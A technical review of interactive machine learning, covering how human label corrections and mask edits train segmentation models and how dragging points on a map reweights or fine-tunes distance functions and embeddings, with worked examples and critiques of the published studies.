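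The evidence favours having people start by labelling items they pick from visible groups, then adding items the algorithm selects once there are enough labels for its uncertainty to be a useful guide. However, most of the participants had computing backgrounds, and the studies mostly measured accuracy on the collection being labelled. If the items are slow to read or the classes overlap on the map, it is probably better to start with a queue.

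### Fixing one outline or training for the next

An outline on an image is a set of labels that assign each pixel to an object or to the background. Creating these labels is called segmentation, and the result is a mask. A biologist might correct a mask by clicking on a missed part of a cell or by painting over background that the model has included. Whether these corrections also improve the mask for the next image depends on how the software uses them.

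Segment Anything, a segmentation model released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box, and returns a mask to fit the prompt. If the mask spills over the edge of a cell, a biologist can click on the spill, which may produce a better one. These clicks don't change the model's weights, so correcting one image doesn't improve the model's performance on the next, although someone could later use the finished masks as training data.

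Changing the weights doesn't guarantee a wider effect either. BIFSeg, one of the systems that Sporring reviews, adjusts a network to the particular image that the user is correcting. The study of it used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two masks A and B:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score measures how much two masks overlap. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels score 180/200, or 90%. Two clinical users marked errors in outlines of brain tumours. From the same marks, BIFSeg produced outlines of the tumour core with a Dice score of 87.5%, against 85.9% for a method that refined the outline without adjusting the network. The improvement applied only to the image that contained the marks.

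Corrections can also improve results on later images without changing the model's weights. MultiverSeg stores finished images with their masks and uses them when it segments another image. The corrections are stored for reuse, like the saved comments in *Learning to Repair*, although the evaluation of MultiverSeg used simulated corrections.

Other tools train a reusable model on the marks. The update rule is the same sum as before, with pixels in place of photographs, but the software also needs a rule for pixels the user left unmarked. Sporring warns against treating them as approved, because the user may not have looked at that part of the image or noticed the error. RootPainter, which learns from brush strokes, treats unmarked areas as unknown. In Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells, the user corrects and completes the whole mask, so the software can train on all of it. Completing a mask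 takes more work per image than adding brush strokes, but it gives the model more to learn from.

### What the segmentation studies measured

Crayons, introduced by Fails and Olsen in 2003, was an early tool of this kind. Users painted examples onto a picture, looked at how the software classified the other pixels, and painted over the mistakes. Sporring reports that ten users trained it to find skin using two learning algorithms. They reached 97.5% agreement with a reference answer in three to four minutes with the algorithm that updated more slowly, but needed more than ten minutes with the other. The slower-updating algorithm needed less time overall because it generalised better from the strokes it had. This qualifies the advice that updates should be rapid, since waiting a little longer for a better model can save several rounds of correction. However, the study compared only two algorithms,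 gave no confidence intervals or significance tests, and did not compare painted corrections with other ways of training a classifier.

RootPainter comes closer to testing whether correcting a model beats ordinary labelling. Across three datasets, two annotators spent equal time on corrective annotation, in which they marked the model's errors, and dense annotation, in which they labelled images in full. The researchers then used each trained model to take measurements from held-out images and compared these with reference measurements. R-squared, which is 1 when the two sets of measurements are perfectly related, averaged 0.80 for corrective annotation and 0.75 for dense annotation.

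This is a test on unseen images, but the difference is small beside the uncertainty. The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.07. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.08$$

which is larger than the difference of 0.05. The study's own test found no significant effect. Sporring concludes that it establishes neither that corrections are better nor that the two methods are equally good. The annotators were also authors of the study, and they always did the corrective annotation first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

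RootPainter3D applied the approach to three-dimensional medical scans, with a physician outlining 933 hearts while the model trained on the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, against 421 seconds by hand, a saving of 71%. Each heart was new to the model when the physician opened it, so the quick corrections late in the series are indirect evidence that the model's training helped it outline new scans. On 20 hearts, the corrected outlines matched hand-drawn ones with a Dice score of 0.952, which suggests that the physician did not save time by accepting poor outlines. The score does not measure how accurate the model was without corrections.

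The saving was measured for one physician at the end of the process. Multiplying it by 933 would overstate the total, because the model had much less data to learn from at the beginning. The timings also exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more. A more recent study of a system called XpertLoop also timed corrections after the model had improved. Its greatest saving was 90% for kidneys and 48% for tumours, with one annotator for each task.

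Cellpose 2.0 measures annotation effort by the number of objects drawn by hand instead of by time. For one category of cell images, an annotator drew 167 objects when correcting a pretrained model that retrained after each image, compared with 663 when annotating without this help. For a second category, the figures were 158 and 897. After training on 100 to 200 objects, the model agreed with the annotator on test images almost as well as the annotator agreed with their own earlier work. This agreement is better evidence about unseen images than a saving in time would be, though it again comes from one person.

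The counts of 167 and 663 don't establish a fourfold reduction in effort, because they leave out the time spent inspecting outlines that turned out to be right. In another annotation study that Sporring discusses, people took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no clicks. The comparison also combines the benefit of pretraining on other cell images with the benefit of retraining as the annotator worked. A laboratory with an unusual kind of image, for which no suitable pretrained model exists, should expect a smaller benefit.

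A study of Segment Anything for Microscopy shows that the quality of finished outlines can be a misleading guide to how well a model will perform on new images. Five people annotated organoids, which are miniature organs grown in a laboratory, with either a fine-tuned version of this tool or CellPose. Both took 0.7 seconds per object. On the images that people annotated, CellPose scored higher for mask quality, 0.76 against 0.72. On separate test images, the microscopy tool scored higher, 0.51 against 0.42. The better choice therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs only the annotated images or plans to process thousands more.

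### When to correct labels

Label correction suits cases where the model fails because its training data has wrong labels or too few examples, and the user can recognise the right answer. A nurse who sees that a record has the wrong diagnosis can fix it without knowing how the model works. If the features leave out information needed to get the answer right, such as the freshness of the fish, someone has to change the features instead.

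Users should settle disagreements about what labels mean before they relabel anything. When two experts would label an item differently, changing its label replaces one opinion with another, and a third person may change it back. Users should also settle the meaning if their own idea of the concept has shifted during the work. They may then need to review early labels, since the model would otherwise be retrained on a mix of the old and new definitions.

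A label also leaves out the reason for it. "Not gourmet tuna" could refer to the tin or to the sauce, and the model may need many examples to distinguish the two. *HEPHA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users address this directly by editing rules as well as correcting labels. The tool infers these readable rules from labelled images, such as one that identifies a conference room partly by the presence of a table. In a study with 16 participants, average accuracy was between 87% and 91%, higher than with a conventional image network or a version of the tool without rule editing. But participants needed about six minutes more than with that version, on tasks that took 13 to 17 minutes. Labels are therefore a good first choice when time is short or the reason is hard to put into a rule.

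For outlines, the choice between training a reusable model and prompting an existing one depends largely on how many images remain. Suppose that training takes two extra hours of correction and then saves one minute per image compared with prompting. It would take 120 images to make up the extra time. Training may never save time if prompting already works well enough. Sporring cites a timed study on surgical video in which help from SAM2, a successor to Segment Anything, was faster than repeated training. A biologist with 30 cell images should probably finish them by prompting. One with 3,000 should probably correct a first batch, retrain, and check the model on images outside that batch before continuing.

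## Dragging points to teach a measure of similarity

A label puts an item in a category, but some expert knowledge is about how similar items are. A wine merchant may know that two wines are more alike than they appear on a map of their chemistry, without being able to say which measurements are misleading. Semantic interaction lets the merchant drag the two points together. The software then calculates how much weight to give each feature to fit the new positions.

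The result is a distance function, a formula that takes the features of two items and returns a number for how different they are. The software can apply it to any wine that has been measured on the same features. A drag can therefore affect items nobody has moved, including ones added later.

### From sliders to documents

Some earlier tools let people adjust such formulas with sliders, one for each feature. In *Observation-level Interaction with Statistical Models for Visual Analytics* (2011), Endert, Han and colleagues objected that sliders are hard to use without expert knowledge of the underlying model and become impractical as the number of features grows. They proposed that users move the data points directly, much as intelligence analysts already arranged documents on a screen.

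A move can be exploratory or expressive. In an exploratory move, the user drags a document across the map to see which others follow it, and the formula stays the same. In an expressive move, the user corrects the map by putting two documents together because they are alike, and the software changes the formula for the whole map.

Endert, Fiaux and North (2012) named the approach in *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics* and built ForceSPIRE, a tool for text. It uses simulated springs to connect documents that share keywords, and the springs pull harder when those keywords are more important. If the user drags one document onto another that is pinned in place, ForceSPIRE raises the importance of each keyword the two share by 10% and lowers the importance of the other keywords by the same total amount. Highlighting a phrase or searching for a word also raises its importance. This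 saves the user effort, but searching for "Atlanta" just to rule it out still raises its importance.

In the one trial that Endert and colleagues describe, a computer science student spent 70 minutes with ForceSPIRE and found a fictional terrorist plot hidden in 50 documents. They did not compare ForceSPIRE with an ordinary display, and said that a formal user study was still needed. Bradel, North and colleagues write in *Multi-Model Semantic Interaction for Text Analytics* that the technique does not inherently scale past hundreds of documents.

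### How Dis-Function calculates new weights

ForceSPIRE raises importance by the same 10% however far the user drags a document. *Dis-Function* (Brown, Liu and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that calculates the change from the drag itself. It starts from this distance between items i and j:

$$D(x_i, x_j \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \theta_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

Here x with the subscripts i and k is the value of feature k for item i, and θ with the subscript k is the weight on that feature. Each weight shows how much a single feature counts, so the weights are easy to interpret, unlike those inside a neural network. Initially, all M features have the same weight, 1/M. The software then draws the map with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances on the map match the calculated distances as closely as possible.

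The user marks two sets of points, Y₁ and Y₂, and moves them closer together or farther apart. For every pair with one point in each set, the software calculates

$$U_{ij} = \frac{\text{intended distance on the screen}}{\text{original distance on the screen}}$$

Halving the distance between a pair of points gives a U of 0.5, and doubling it gives 2. For all other pairs, U is 1, which means their distance should stay the same.

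These other pairs could easily swamp the user's request. A map of 178 wines has 15,753 pairs, and a user who drags five wines towards ten others changes only 50 of them. Dis-Function therefore multiplies the terms for the moved pairs by

$$L_{ij} = \frac{N(N-1)}{|Y_1|\,|Y_2|} - 1$$

where N is the number of points on the map and the vertical bars stand for the number of points in a set. In this example L is about 629, while for unmoved pairs it is 1. Brown and colleagues call this weighting "heuristic and somewhat ad hoc".

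The new feature weights are the ones that make the following total as small as possible:

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i<j} L_{ij}\Big(D(x_i,x_j \mid \theta) - U_{ij}\,D(x_i,x_j \mid \theta^{\text{old}})\Big)^2$$

Each term compares a pair's new distance with a target, which is its old distance multiplied by U. For an unmoved pair, the target is the old distance, so weights that change many of these distances increase the total. This keeps the map fairly steady from one round to the next. The software preserves earlier drags only through the old weights, so later drags can gradually undo them.

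### One drag, step by step

Suppose a map shows three wines, described only by sweetness and acidity. Wine A is at (0,0), B is at (0,1) and C is at (1,0), so A and B differ only in acidity, and A and C differ only in sweetness. Sweetness and acidity each start with a weight of 0.5.

If s is the weight on sweetness and a is the weight on acidity, the distance from A to B is a, from A to C is s, and from B to C is s + a. The old distances are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

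The user now halves the distance between A and B. For this pair U is 0.5, so the target is 0.25, and L is (3 × 2)/(1 × 1) − 1 = 5. The total to minimise is

$$5(a - 0.25)^2 + (s - 0.5)^2 + (s + a - 1)^2$$

At the minimum, a tiny change in either weight makes no difference to the total. Setting the two slopes to zero gives

$$2s + a = 1.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s + 6a = 2.25$$

The solution is s ≈ 0.61 and a ≈ 0.27.

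| Pair | Old distance | Target | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Acidity now counts for less because A and B differ only in acidity. Sweetness counts for more, even though the user did not move C, because lowering the weight on acidity alone would also have brought B much closer to C. The extra weight on sweetness partly offsets that. The two weights no longer add up to 1 because the objective doesn't require it. Their ratio determines which wines look alike, and sweetness now counts 2.25 times as much as acidity.

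The correction also changes distances between wines the user never compared. A fourth wine at (1,1), for example, is as sweet as C and as acidic as B. Its distance from C falls from 0.5 under the old weights to 0.27 under the new ones. This is an improvement if acidity matters less than the map suggested, but a mistake if the user put A and B together for some other reason, such as their grape.

Brown and colleagues describe L as the ratio of unchanged to changed pairs, which is 2 in this example. Their formula gives 5 because N(N − 1) counts every pair twice. With an L of 2, the weights would be 0.60 and 0.30, so the difference matters little here.

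### Ten people and 178 wines

Brown and colleagues tested Dis-Function with ten people from Tufts University. They used 178 wines from three classes, with 13 features for each wine, and added ten features of random numbers. Colours on the map showed each wine's class, and the researchers asked participants to move points of the same colour closer together. Participants were satisfied with the separation after 4 to 12 rounds, 7.3 on average. For all ten participants, the random features ended up with low weights.

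The researchers tested the weights with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the class of the item closest to it. They hid the class of one wine at a time and predicted it from the other 177. Accuracy was 0.89 (about 20 mistakes) with equal weights and between 0.92 and 0.97 (about 5 to 14 mistakes) with the participants' weights.

The study shows that people can produce useful weights by dragging points, without editing a formula. But it is weak evidence that a domain expert could improve a model on new cases. The participants didn't need to know anything about wine because the colours gave them the right answers. An expert would have to judge similarity without the colours, and would sometimes be wrong. If every wine already had a correct label, software could learn directly from the labels without anyone dragging points.

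Brown and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same wines that participants had arranged. Each wine's class was hidden from the classifier, but the participant knew it from the wine's colour and might have dragged the wine into the right group. Testing on wines kept off the map until the end would have been fairer.

The only comparison was with equal weights, which gave the random features 43% of the total weight (10/23). Brown and colleagues discuss automatic methods that learn a distance function from similar and dissimilar pairs, and note that class labels can supply those pairs. They did not run any of these methods on the wine labels, so an automatic method might have done just as well. They also give no accuracy for the original 13 features alone. Much of the improvement may have come from removing the noise they had added.

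Participants in the study soon found that moving only a few points barely changed the weights, and that dragging stray wines into the centre of their group worked better. Pushing groups apart is less reliable, because two points can separate in any direction but approach each other in only one. After such a move, the whole map sometimes turned and was hard to relate to the previous one. Brown and colleagues suggest instead moving each group closer to points that lie far from the other group. Updates took about a second with the wines, but the time grows with the square of the number of points.

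### The inverse projection in Andromeda

Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a more direct way to turn a drag into a set of weights. *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)* (Leman, House and colleagues, 2013) describes the general method. After the user rearranges the display, the software looks for the settings that would have produced the new arrangement, which mathematicians call an inverse problem.

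Andromeda, a tool for exploring data with many features, applies this method to weighted multidimensional scaling. Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*, give the calculation in both directions. To draw the map, the software holds the feature weights w fixed and looks for positions r that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert r_i - r_j\rVert - d_w(x_i,x_j)\Big)^2, \qquad d_w(x_i,x_j) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}$$

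The first part of each term is the distance between the items on the screen, and the second is the weighted distance between their features. After a drag, the software holds the user's new positions fixed and looks for the weights that minimise the same sum, including only the points the user has moved or highlighted. It then redraws the whole map with the new weights.

The same drag can have a different effect in the two tools. On the map of three wines, the starting gaps under Andromeda's formula are 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. Suppose the user drags B halfway to A and highlights all three points. The gaps become 0.35, 0.71 and 0.79. If the weights must add up to 1, as in the earlier Virginia Tech work, the best fit is 0.8 for sweetness and 0.2 for acidity. These weights reproduce the user's arrangement exactly, except for its overall size.

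Sweetness therefore counts four times as much as acidity in Andromeda, but only 2.25 times as much in Dis-Function. This is partly because Dis-Function tries to keep B and C at their old distance, even though B has moved closer to C on the screen. Its distance formula also has no square root, so it applies U, a ratio of on-screen distances, to squared distances. If the map shows ordinary distances, a user who halves a gap is in effect requesting one 71% as long. Dis-Function therefore makes smaller changes, and users may need several rounds to get what they wanted.

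Leman and colleagues demonstrated the inverse method on 25 American cities. Each city had ten real features, such as latitude, income and divorce rate, and 20 features of random noise. The researchers dragged Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Miami and New York into roughly their geographical positions. The software then gave longitude a weight of 0.52, latitude 0.47 and all other features a combined 0.01. After the researchers stretched and rotated the new map, the cities lay close to their true locations.

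In one respect this is better evidence than the wine study, because 20 of the cities played no part in the dragging. But the researchers chose an arrangement that two of the features could reproduce almost perfectly, and most expert judgements won't match the data so neatly.

Their other example is closer to ordinary use. They put three college towns on one side of the map and New York and Washington on the other. Politics received a weight of 0.62 and high-school completion 0.22. Four more college towns then landed near the first three, which suggests that the weights had captured a real difference. But five cities provide only ten distances for estimating 30 weights, and quite different weights might fit almost as well, so it would be risky to conclude that politics is what makes a place a college town.

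Research on Andromeda has often examined what people learn from the data. For example, North and House's *Evaluating Differences in Insights from Interactive Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations* analysed the complexity and vocabulary of insights from students in an introductory statistics course. This is a sensible way to judge a tool for exploration, but it does not show whether the students' weights would improve predictions about new items.

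### Which points the user means

A drag is easy to make but often ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who moves a zebra away from a giraffe and towards a rabbit. The user is comparing three animals but has moved only one. Andromeda ignores the giraffe and the rabbit unless the user highlights them too, and earlier users often did not realise this.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by bringing the selected points into the foreground and drawing lines between them. They tested the new display with 69 undergraduates on a data science course who had already learned about this kind of map. When asked to create three pairs of similar animals, 54.5% of students selected the right points with the original display and 80.5% with the new one. Nearly half of the students using the original display therefore gave the software a different instruction from the one they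 intended. The study did not measure whether the resulting weights were any good.

Other drags are clear to a person but give the software almost no usable information. If a user pulls a German shepherd, an otter and a dolphin closer together, all the distances among them shrink by similar amounts. Andromeda uses only relative distances, so the new arrangement amounts to little more than a smaller copy of the old one, and the animals spread out again after the update. To make a group tighter, the software needs some distances outside the group for comparison.

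The revised version randomly picks three animals the user has not moved and includes the existing distances among them in the calculation. In simulations, it formed tighter groups than the original. But the outcome depended heavily on which three animals the software picked, and the researchers could not find a rule for picking good ones. The same drag can therefore have different effects, which makes it hard for a non-expert to learn by trial and error.

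Wenskovitch and North (2017), in *Observation-Level Interaction with Clustering and Dimension Reduction Algorithms*, reduced the ambiguity by drawing boundaries around groups. A drag changes the weights only if it moves an item into or out of a group, so the user can see what the item is being moved towards or away from.

Wenskovitch and North's update rule is less convincing. When an item joins a group, the rule lowers the weights of the features it shares with the group and raises the weights of those on which it differs, which is the opposite of what Dis-Function does. With wines A and B, it would lower the weight on sweetness and raise the weight on acidity, pushing the two wines farther apart. In their demonstration, moving a grizzly bear from the pets to the predators caused the polar bear to join the pets, and the user had to move it by hand. Several later changes looked sensible,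 including the walrus joining the aquatic animals. But they did not measure accuracy, and they planned to replace the rule with a true inverse of the layout.

### What feature weights cannot express

Even a perfect update rule can only choose among the distance functions that its formula allows. A single set of weights applies to the whole map, so a feature cannot matter for one kind of item and be irrelevant for another. A feature's meaning also cannot depend on a second feature.

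Suppose a chef wants to group dishes that are at the right temperature, which is cold for raw dishes and hot for cooked ones. If the features are "cooked" and "hot", each either 0 or 1, the correct dishes are at (0,0) and (1,1). Their distance in Dis-Function is the sum of the two features' weights. A raw dish that someone has heated is at (0,1), so its distance from the correct raw dish is just the weight on "hot". However the chef drags the points, no positive weights can put the two correct dishes closer to each other than to the heated raw dish.

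A more flexible formula, such as the Mahalanobis distance, could solve this. Brown and colleagues describe it as the most common choice in research on learning distances. It also accounts for combinations of features, so it could compare dishes by the difference between "hot" and "cooked", which is zero for both correct dishes. Brown and colleagues chose simple weights because people can easily read them as the importance of each feature. A formula with more combinations would be harder to check and would take more drags to learn.

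Weights also cannot show which of several related features the user had in mind. Endert, Han and colleagues used data on school spending and exam results in American states. They dragged apart two states that they expected to have different scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam. The new map split the states into a group with high scores and a group with low scores, but the groups also differed in the share of students who took the exam. Spending did not explain the groups. The drag could not show whether the user cared about scores or participation, because the two features separated the states in much the same way.

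The most basic limit is that dragging points can't teach a distinction the features don't capture. *DeepVA* (2020) describes attempts to separate 50 photographs of deer from 50 of birds using Andromeda's inverse method. When the features described only colour, the researchers dragged three deer to one corner and three other images to another, but the map still grouped the photographs by colour. They moved six more, and almost all the photographs collapsed into one cluster. Further attempts also failed. The method worked when the features came from a neural network that had learned to recognise objects.

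A user who saw only the failed map could not easily tell whether the features were inadequate or the photographs were poorly chosen. One check is to compare the features of two items that the user considers very different. If the features are almost identical, dragging those items apart will not help, because every weight multiplies a difference close to zero.

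## Using neural networks and language models to interpret dragged items

The wine merchant could interpret the result of a drag because each weight belonged to a named measurement, such as acidity. When the items are texts or photographs, the features are usually the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, and no single number means anything to the user. Sliders for adjusting the weights directly would not help, so *DeepVA* favours dragging for such features. But a drag that only reweights the numbers can't add information that the embedding leaves out.

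Some researchers have tried retraining the network that computes the embedding, so that a drag changes the features themselves. Others have tried using a large language model, the kind of text-generating network behind chatbots, to describe the user's likely reason for a drag.

### How DeepSI trains on dragged distances

*DeepSI* (Bian and North, 2021) uses BERT, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. BERT has about 110 million weights and turns each document into an embedding of 768 numbers. DeepSI fine-tunes BERT, meaning it continues the network's training on a small amount of new data, in this case the user's drags.

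At the start, BERT computes an embedding for every document, and multidimensional scaling draws the map. The user drags some documents to new positions and clicks a button to update the model. The software then measures how far apart the moved documents are on the screen and looks for network weights w that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j\le n}\Big(\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert-\lVert \text{BERT}(d_i,w)-\text{BERT}(d_j,w)\rVert\Big)^2$$

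Here d is the text of a document, y is the position the user gave it, and n is the number of documents the user moved. If the embeddings of two articles are 1 apart and the user places the articles 0.2 apart, the pair adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the total. For every weight in the network, the software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the total, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. After repeating this step, it runs all the documents through the changed network and redraws the map.

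DeepSI's formula is nearly the same as Andromeda's, but DeepSI changes the network that produces the features instead of reweighting them. It can therefore learn combinations that reweighting can't, such as whether a dish's temperature suits the way the chef prepared it. The calculation leaves out documents that the user didn't move, but their embeddings still change because they pass through the same network.

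This freedom also makes the result harder to predict. Twelve moved documents supply only 66 distances, and a network with 110 million weights could match them in many ways. BERT's earlier training helps, because a network that already represents topics needs only a small change to bring articles on one topic together, but this training doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the property the user had in mind.

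### DeepSI against a fixed embedding

Bian and North compared DeepSI, which fine-tunes BERT, with a version that left BERT unchanged and learned one weight for each of the 768 numbers BERT produces for an article. An expert picked 62 articles about COVID-19, each on one of four risk factors: cancer, kidney disease, neurological disorders or smoking. The researchers dragged three articles on each factor to a corner of the map, making the same moves for both versions. With fine-tuning, the articles formed four clear clusters, with every article in the right one. With BERT unchanged, the topics still overlapped, and further dragging didn't separate them. That version could only separate two topics without taking the other two into account.

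The researchers had not moved 50 of the articles, so the correction carried over to other items. But they knew the right group for every article they dragged, and the expert had chosen articles that fitted the four groups. Someone with an ordinary collection of papers would have to read some of them first and would find many that fitted no group.

A larger test used simulated drags on 1,821 film reviews, 1,452 research papers from three conferences and 2,389 newsgroup posts on four topics. In each of 200 rounds, a program picked three random items from every class. It set the distance between two items to 0 if they shared a class and to √2 if they didn't. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicted each item's class from the five closest items on the map. Accuracy reached roughly 90% or more on all three collections with fine-tuning. With the fixed embedding, it stayed below 80% on the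 film reviews and hardly rose on the other two collections.

The final scores probably overstate what a person would get. Over 200 rounds, random picks would have included about 63% of the newsgroup posts at least once, so the network had trained on many of the posts used to score it. The steep rise in accuracy in the early rounds, when the program had used far fewer posts, is better evidence of learning from a few examples.

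The simulated drags were also impossible to perform on a flat screen. The newsgroup test set four groups at equal distances from one another, but at most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. A person who dragged the groups to the corners of a square would signal to the network, intentionally or not, that groups at neighbouring corners are more alike than groups at opposite corners.

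### Exact distances or loose groups

*ImageSI* (Lin, Faust and North, 2024) addresses this problem for photographs. The software can fine-tune an image network on the exact distances, as DeepSI does, or on triplets. A triplet consists of an image the user moved, a second that the user put near it and a third that the user put far away. Training brings the first image closer to the second than to the third. Triplets suit a user sorting images into groups, while exact distances suit an arrangement with a meaningful order, such as photographs of a plant from seedling to flower.

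In their example, the initial map grouped pictures of sharks and snakes by animal. To group them by whether the animal's mouth was open instead, the researchers dragged eight pictures with open mouths to one corner and eight with closed mouths to the opposite corner. Reweighting a fixed embedding failed to separate open mouths from closed ones. Training on exact distances mostly separated them, with a few mistakes near the boundary. Training on triplets separated them clearly and still kept sharks and snakes apart within each group.

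To score such maps, researchers often use the silhouette score. For each item it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the item's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. An item that is 2 units from its own group and 4 from the next one scores 0.5. The score for the map is the average over all items. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, is near 0 when they overlap, and is negative when items tend to lie closer to the wrong group.

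Lin and colleagues doubled the score and treated 1 as ideal, because very tight clusters would hide the differences within a group. In simulations with 40 images, it was hard to get above 0.3 on this doubled scale by reweighting, while training on triplets reached about 0.65.

Unlike reweighting, fine-tuning also builds on the changes from earlier drags, which helps a user who is refining a single idea. But Lin and colleagues warn that unrelated or contradictory drags can interfere with the model's training and make the embedding worse. A non-expert who sorts the animals by mouth and then wants to sort them by habitat would have no reason to know that they should probably reset the network first.

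### What NeuralSI altered

DeepSI recalculates the whole map after every update, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of documents. A small change in the network can also produce a very different map. *NeuralSI* (Bian, Faust and North, 2023) replaces multidimensional scaling with one more layer of the network, which converts the 768 numbers directly into two screen coordinates. It first trains this layer to imitate an ordinary map. Each drag then adjusts the layer and BERT together.

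With 1,000 film reviews, the response time fell from 152 seconds in DeepSI to under 3 in NeuralSI. With 1,000 newsgroup posts, it fell from 93 seconds to 14. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because NeuralSI ran entirely on a graphics processor, while DeepSI calculated its maps on a slower general-purpose processor. Still, waiting a minute and a half after each drag would make trial and error impractical.

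The faster system was slightly less accurate. On the 62 COVID-19 articles, those about cancer and kidney disease overlapped after the first 12 moves, and the researchers had to drag six more articles to separate the two groups. In simulations, NeuralSI nearly matched DeepSI on film reviews and newsgroup posts but was clearly worse on the conference papers. Bian and colleagues suspected that the new layer had learned the general-purpose map too well to adapt to a specialised subject. When they started the layer from random numbers instead, it did about as well as DeepSI on those papers, but the initial map was worse.

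NeuralSI can also place a new document on the existing map without recalculating the rest. That would make it easy to test whether a user's corrections work for documents outside the collection, but the reported accuracy is for documents already on the map.

### How CriterionSI names the reason for a drag

A fine-tuned network gives the user a new map but no statement of what it has learned. If the open-mouthed animals happened to have brighter backgrounds, the user might not notice that the network had learned brightness. CriterionSI, a system from 2026, instead uses a language model to name the property. In this system, a criterion is a property that people can describe and sort by, such as action, location or mood. The system doesn't need a list of criteria in advance, which is useful because users often work out what they are looking for only as they sort.

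After a user drags an image, the language model proposes criteria that could explain the move. Later drags add support to the criteria that fit them, and the system activates a criterion once it has enough support. The language model then labels every image in the collection according to that criterion. The software rescales the distances between images to reflect the labels, combines the result with the user's own drags, and redraws the map.

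Suppose a user drags a photograph of a birthday party next to one of cheering football fans. The reason could be joy, crowds or bright colours. If the user then adds a photograph of a lone hiker smiling on a grey mountain, that supports only joy. Waiting for later drags to support one reason keeps the system from rearranging the whole collection after one ambiguous drag, but the first few drags may seem to have little effect.

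Unlike DeepSI, CriterionSI has a labelling step, so a drag affects other items through a word, which the language model applies to images the user may never have looked at. In DeepSI, a drag affects them only by changing the network's weights.

In tests with simulated drags, CriterionSI found the intended criterion and refined it over successive drags, and the map gradually came to match it. But the simulated drags followed a definite criterion. A person who is still working out what to look for may give the language model much less consistent evidence.

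CriterionSI is meant for people who can't yet name their criterion. *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping* (2025) presents the opposite approach, in which the user types the categories and the map rearranges to emphasise them. This leaves less room for misunderstanding, but it only helps users who already know their categories.

### Steering text maps without retraining

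Two more methods from 2026 use language models to rearrange maps of documents. Neither changes the embedding model, so they also work with a commercial service that returns embeddings but keeps its weights private. In both, the user selects a few documents and groups them.

Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, process each document separately. The language model first writes a "cluster card" for each group, with a name, a description and short rules for what belongs and what doesn't. It then compares every other document with the cards. If a document fits a group, the model writes a note explaining why, and if the match is weak or ambiguous, it leaves the document alone. The software computes an embedding of the note and blends it with the embedding of the original text:

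$$E'=(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,E_{\text{note}}$$

The number α sets how strongly the notes affect the map. In a demonstration with 120 product reviews, grouping a few examples by product type produced one map, and grouping examples by praise or complaint produced another. The user could switch between the maps without retraining anything.

The researchers measured the effect on 112 research papers in four subject groups, with five simulated examples per group. The doubled silhouette score started at 0.21 and rose by 0.40 with α at 0.75 and by 0.47 with α at 1. Replacing the notes with random passages from the same papers lowered the score, so the improvement came from the content of the notes and not merely from adding text. But the highest-scoring map, with α at 1, uses only the language model's notes about the papers and not the papers themselves, which is a reason not to choose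 α by silhouette score alone.

The language model wrote notes for about 13% of the remaining papers when given one example per group, and for about 96% when given five. Every paper in this test belonged to one of the four groups, so the high figure is not a problem here. A collection with many irrelevant documents would better test whether the model avoids writing notes for them.

Processing documents one by one takes a lot of computation. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a single request to the language model to describe all the groups. For each group, the software averages the embeddings of the user's examples and combines that average, with equal weight, with the embedding of the description to get a prototype, a point that represents the group. Documents then move towards the prototypes they resemble,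 and those with the strongest resemblance move farthest. Documents that resemble no prototype stay where they are.

The researchers compared the two methods on about 5,000 COVID-19 articles in four categories, again with five simulated examples per category. Costs are based on the prices of GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model they used.

| | One request per document | One request for all groups |
|---|---|---|
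| Requests to the language model | 5,001 | 1 |
| Cost of one update | $32.35 | $0.025 |
| Rise in doubled silhouette score (from 0.435) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Rise in share of nearest neighbours from the same category (from 0.78) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Articles matched to the right category | 80% | 70% |

Twenty examples were enough for either method to sort most of a large collection correctly. The cheap method separated the categories about as well as the expensive one overall, but it made more mistakes with individual articles because it pulls every document in a group towards the same point. It suits a first overview, while the expensive method is better for someone who needs to trust the position of each article. At $32 an update, though, few people would use the expensive method for trial and error.

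The follow-up also tested prototypes made only from the averaged examples, with no language model. These matched 64% of articles to the right category and raised the silhouette score by 0.25. Adding the language model's description raised these figures to 70% and 0.30. The scores varied considerably over the three repetitions, so the language model's contribution to the separation is uncertain, and its descriptions may be useful mainly because people can read them.

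### A reason the user can reject

A readable description lets the user catch a misunderstanding that they would miss in a set of weights. Suppose a user suspects that a classifier fails on dark photographs and drags several of them together. If the photographs also look gloomy, the language model may describe the group by mood, and the user can read that description and reject it. With DeepSI, the user would see only a new arrangement of points and would have to guess what the network had learned.

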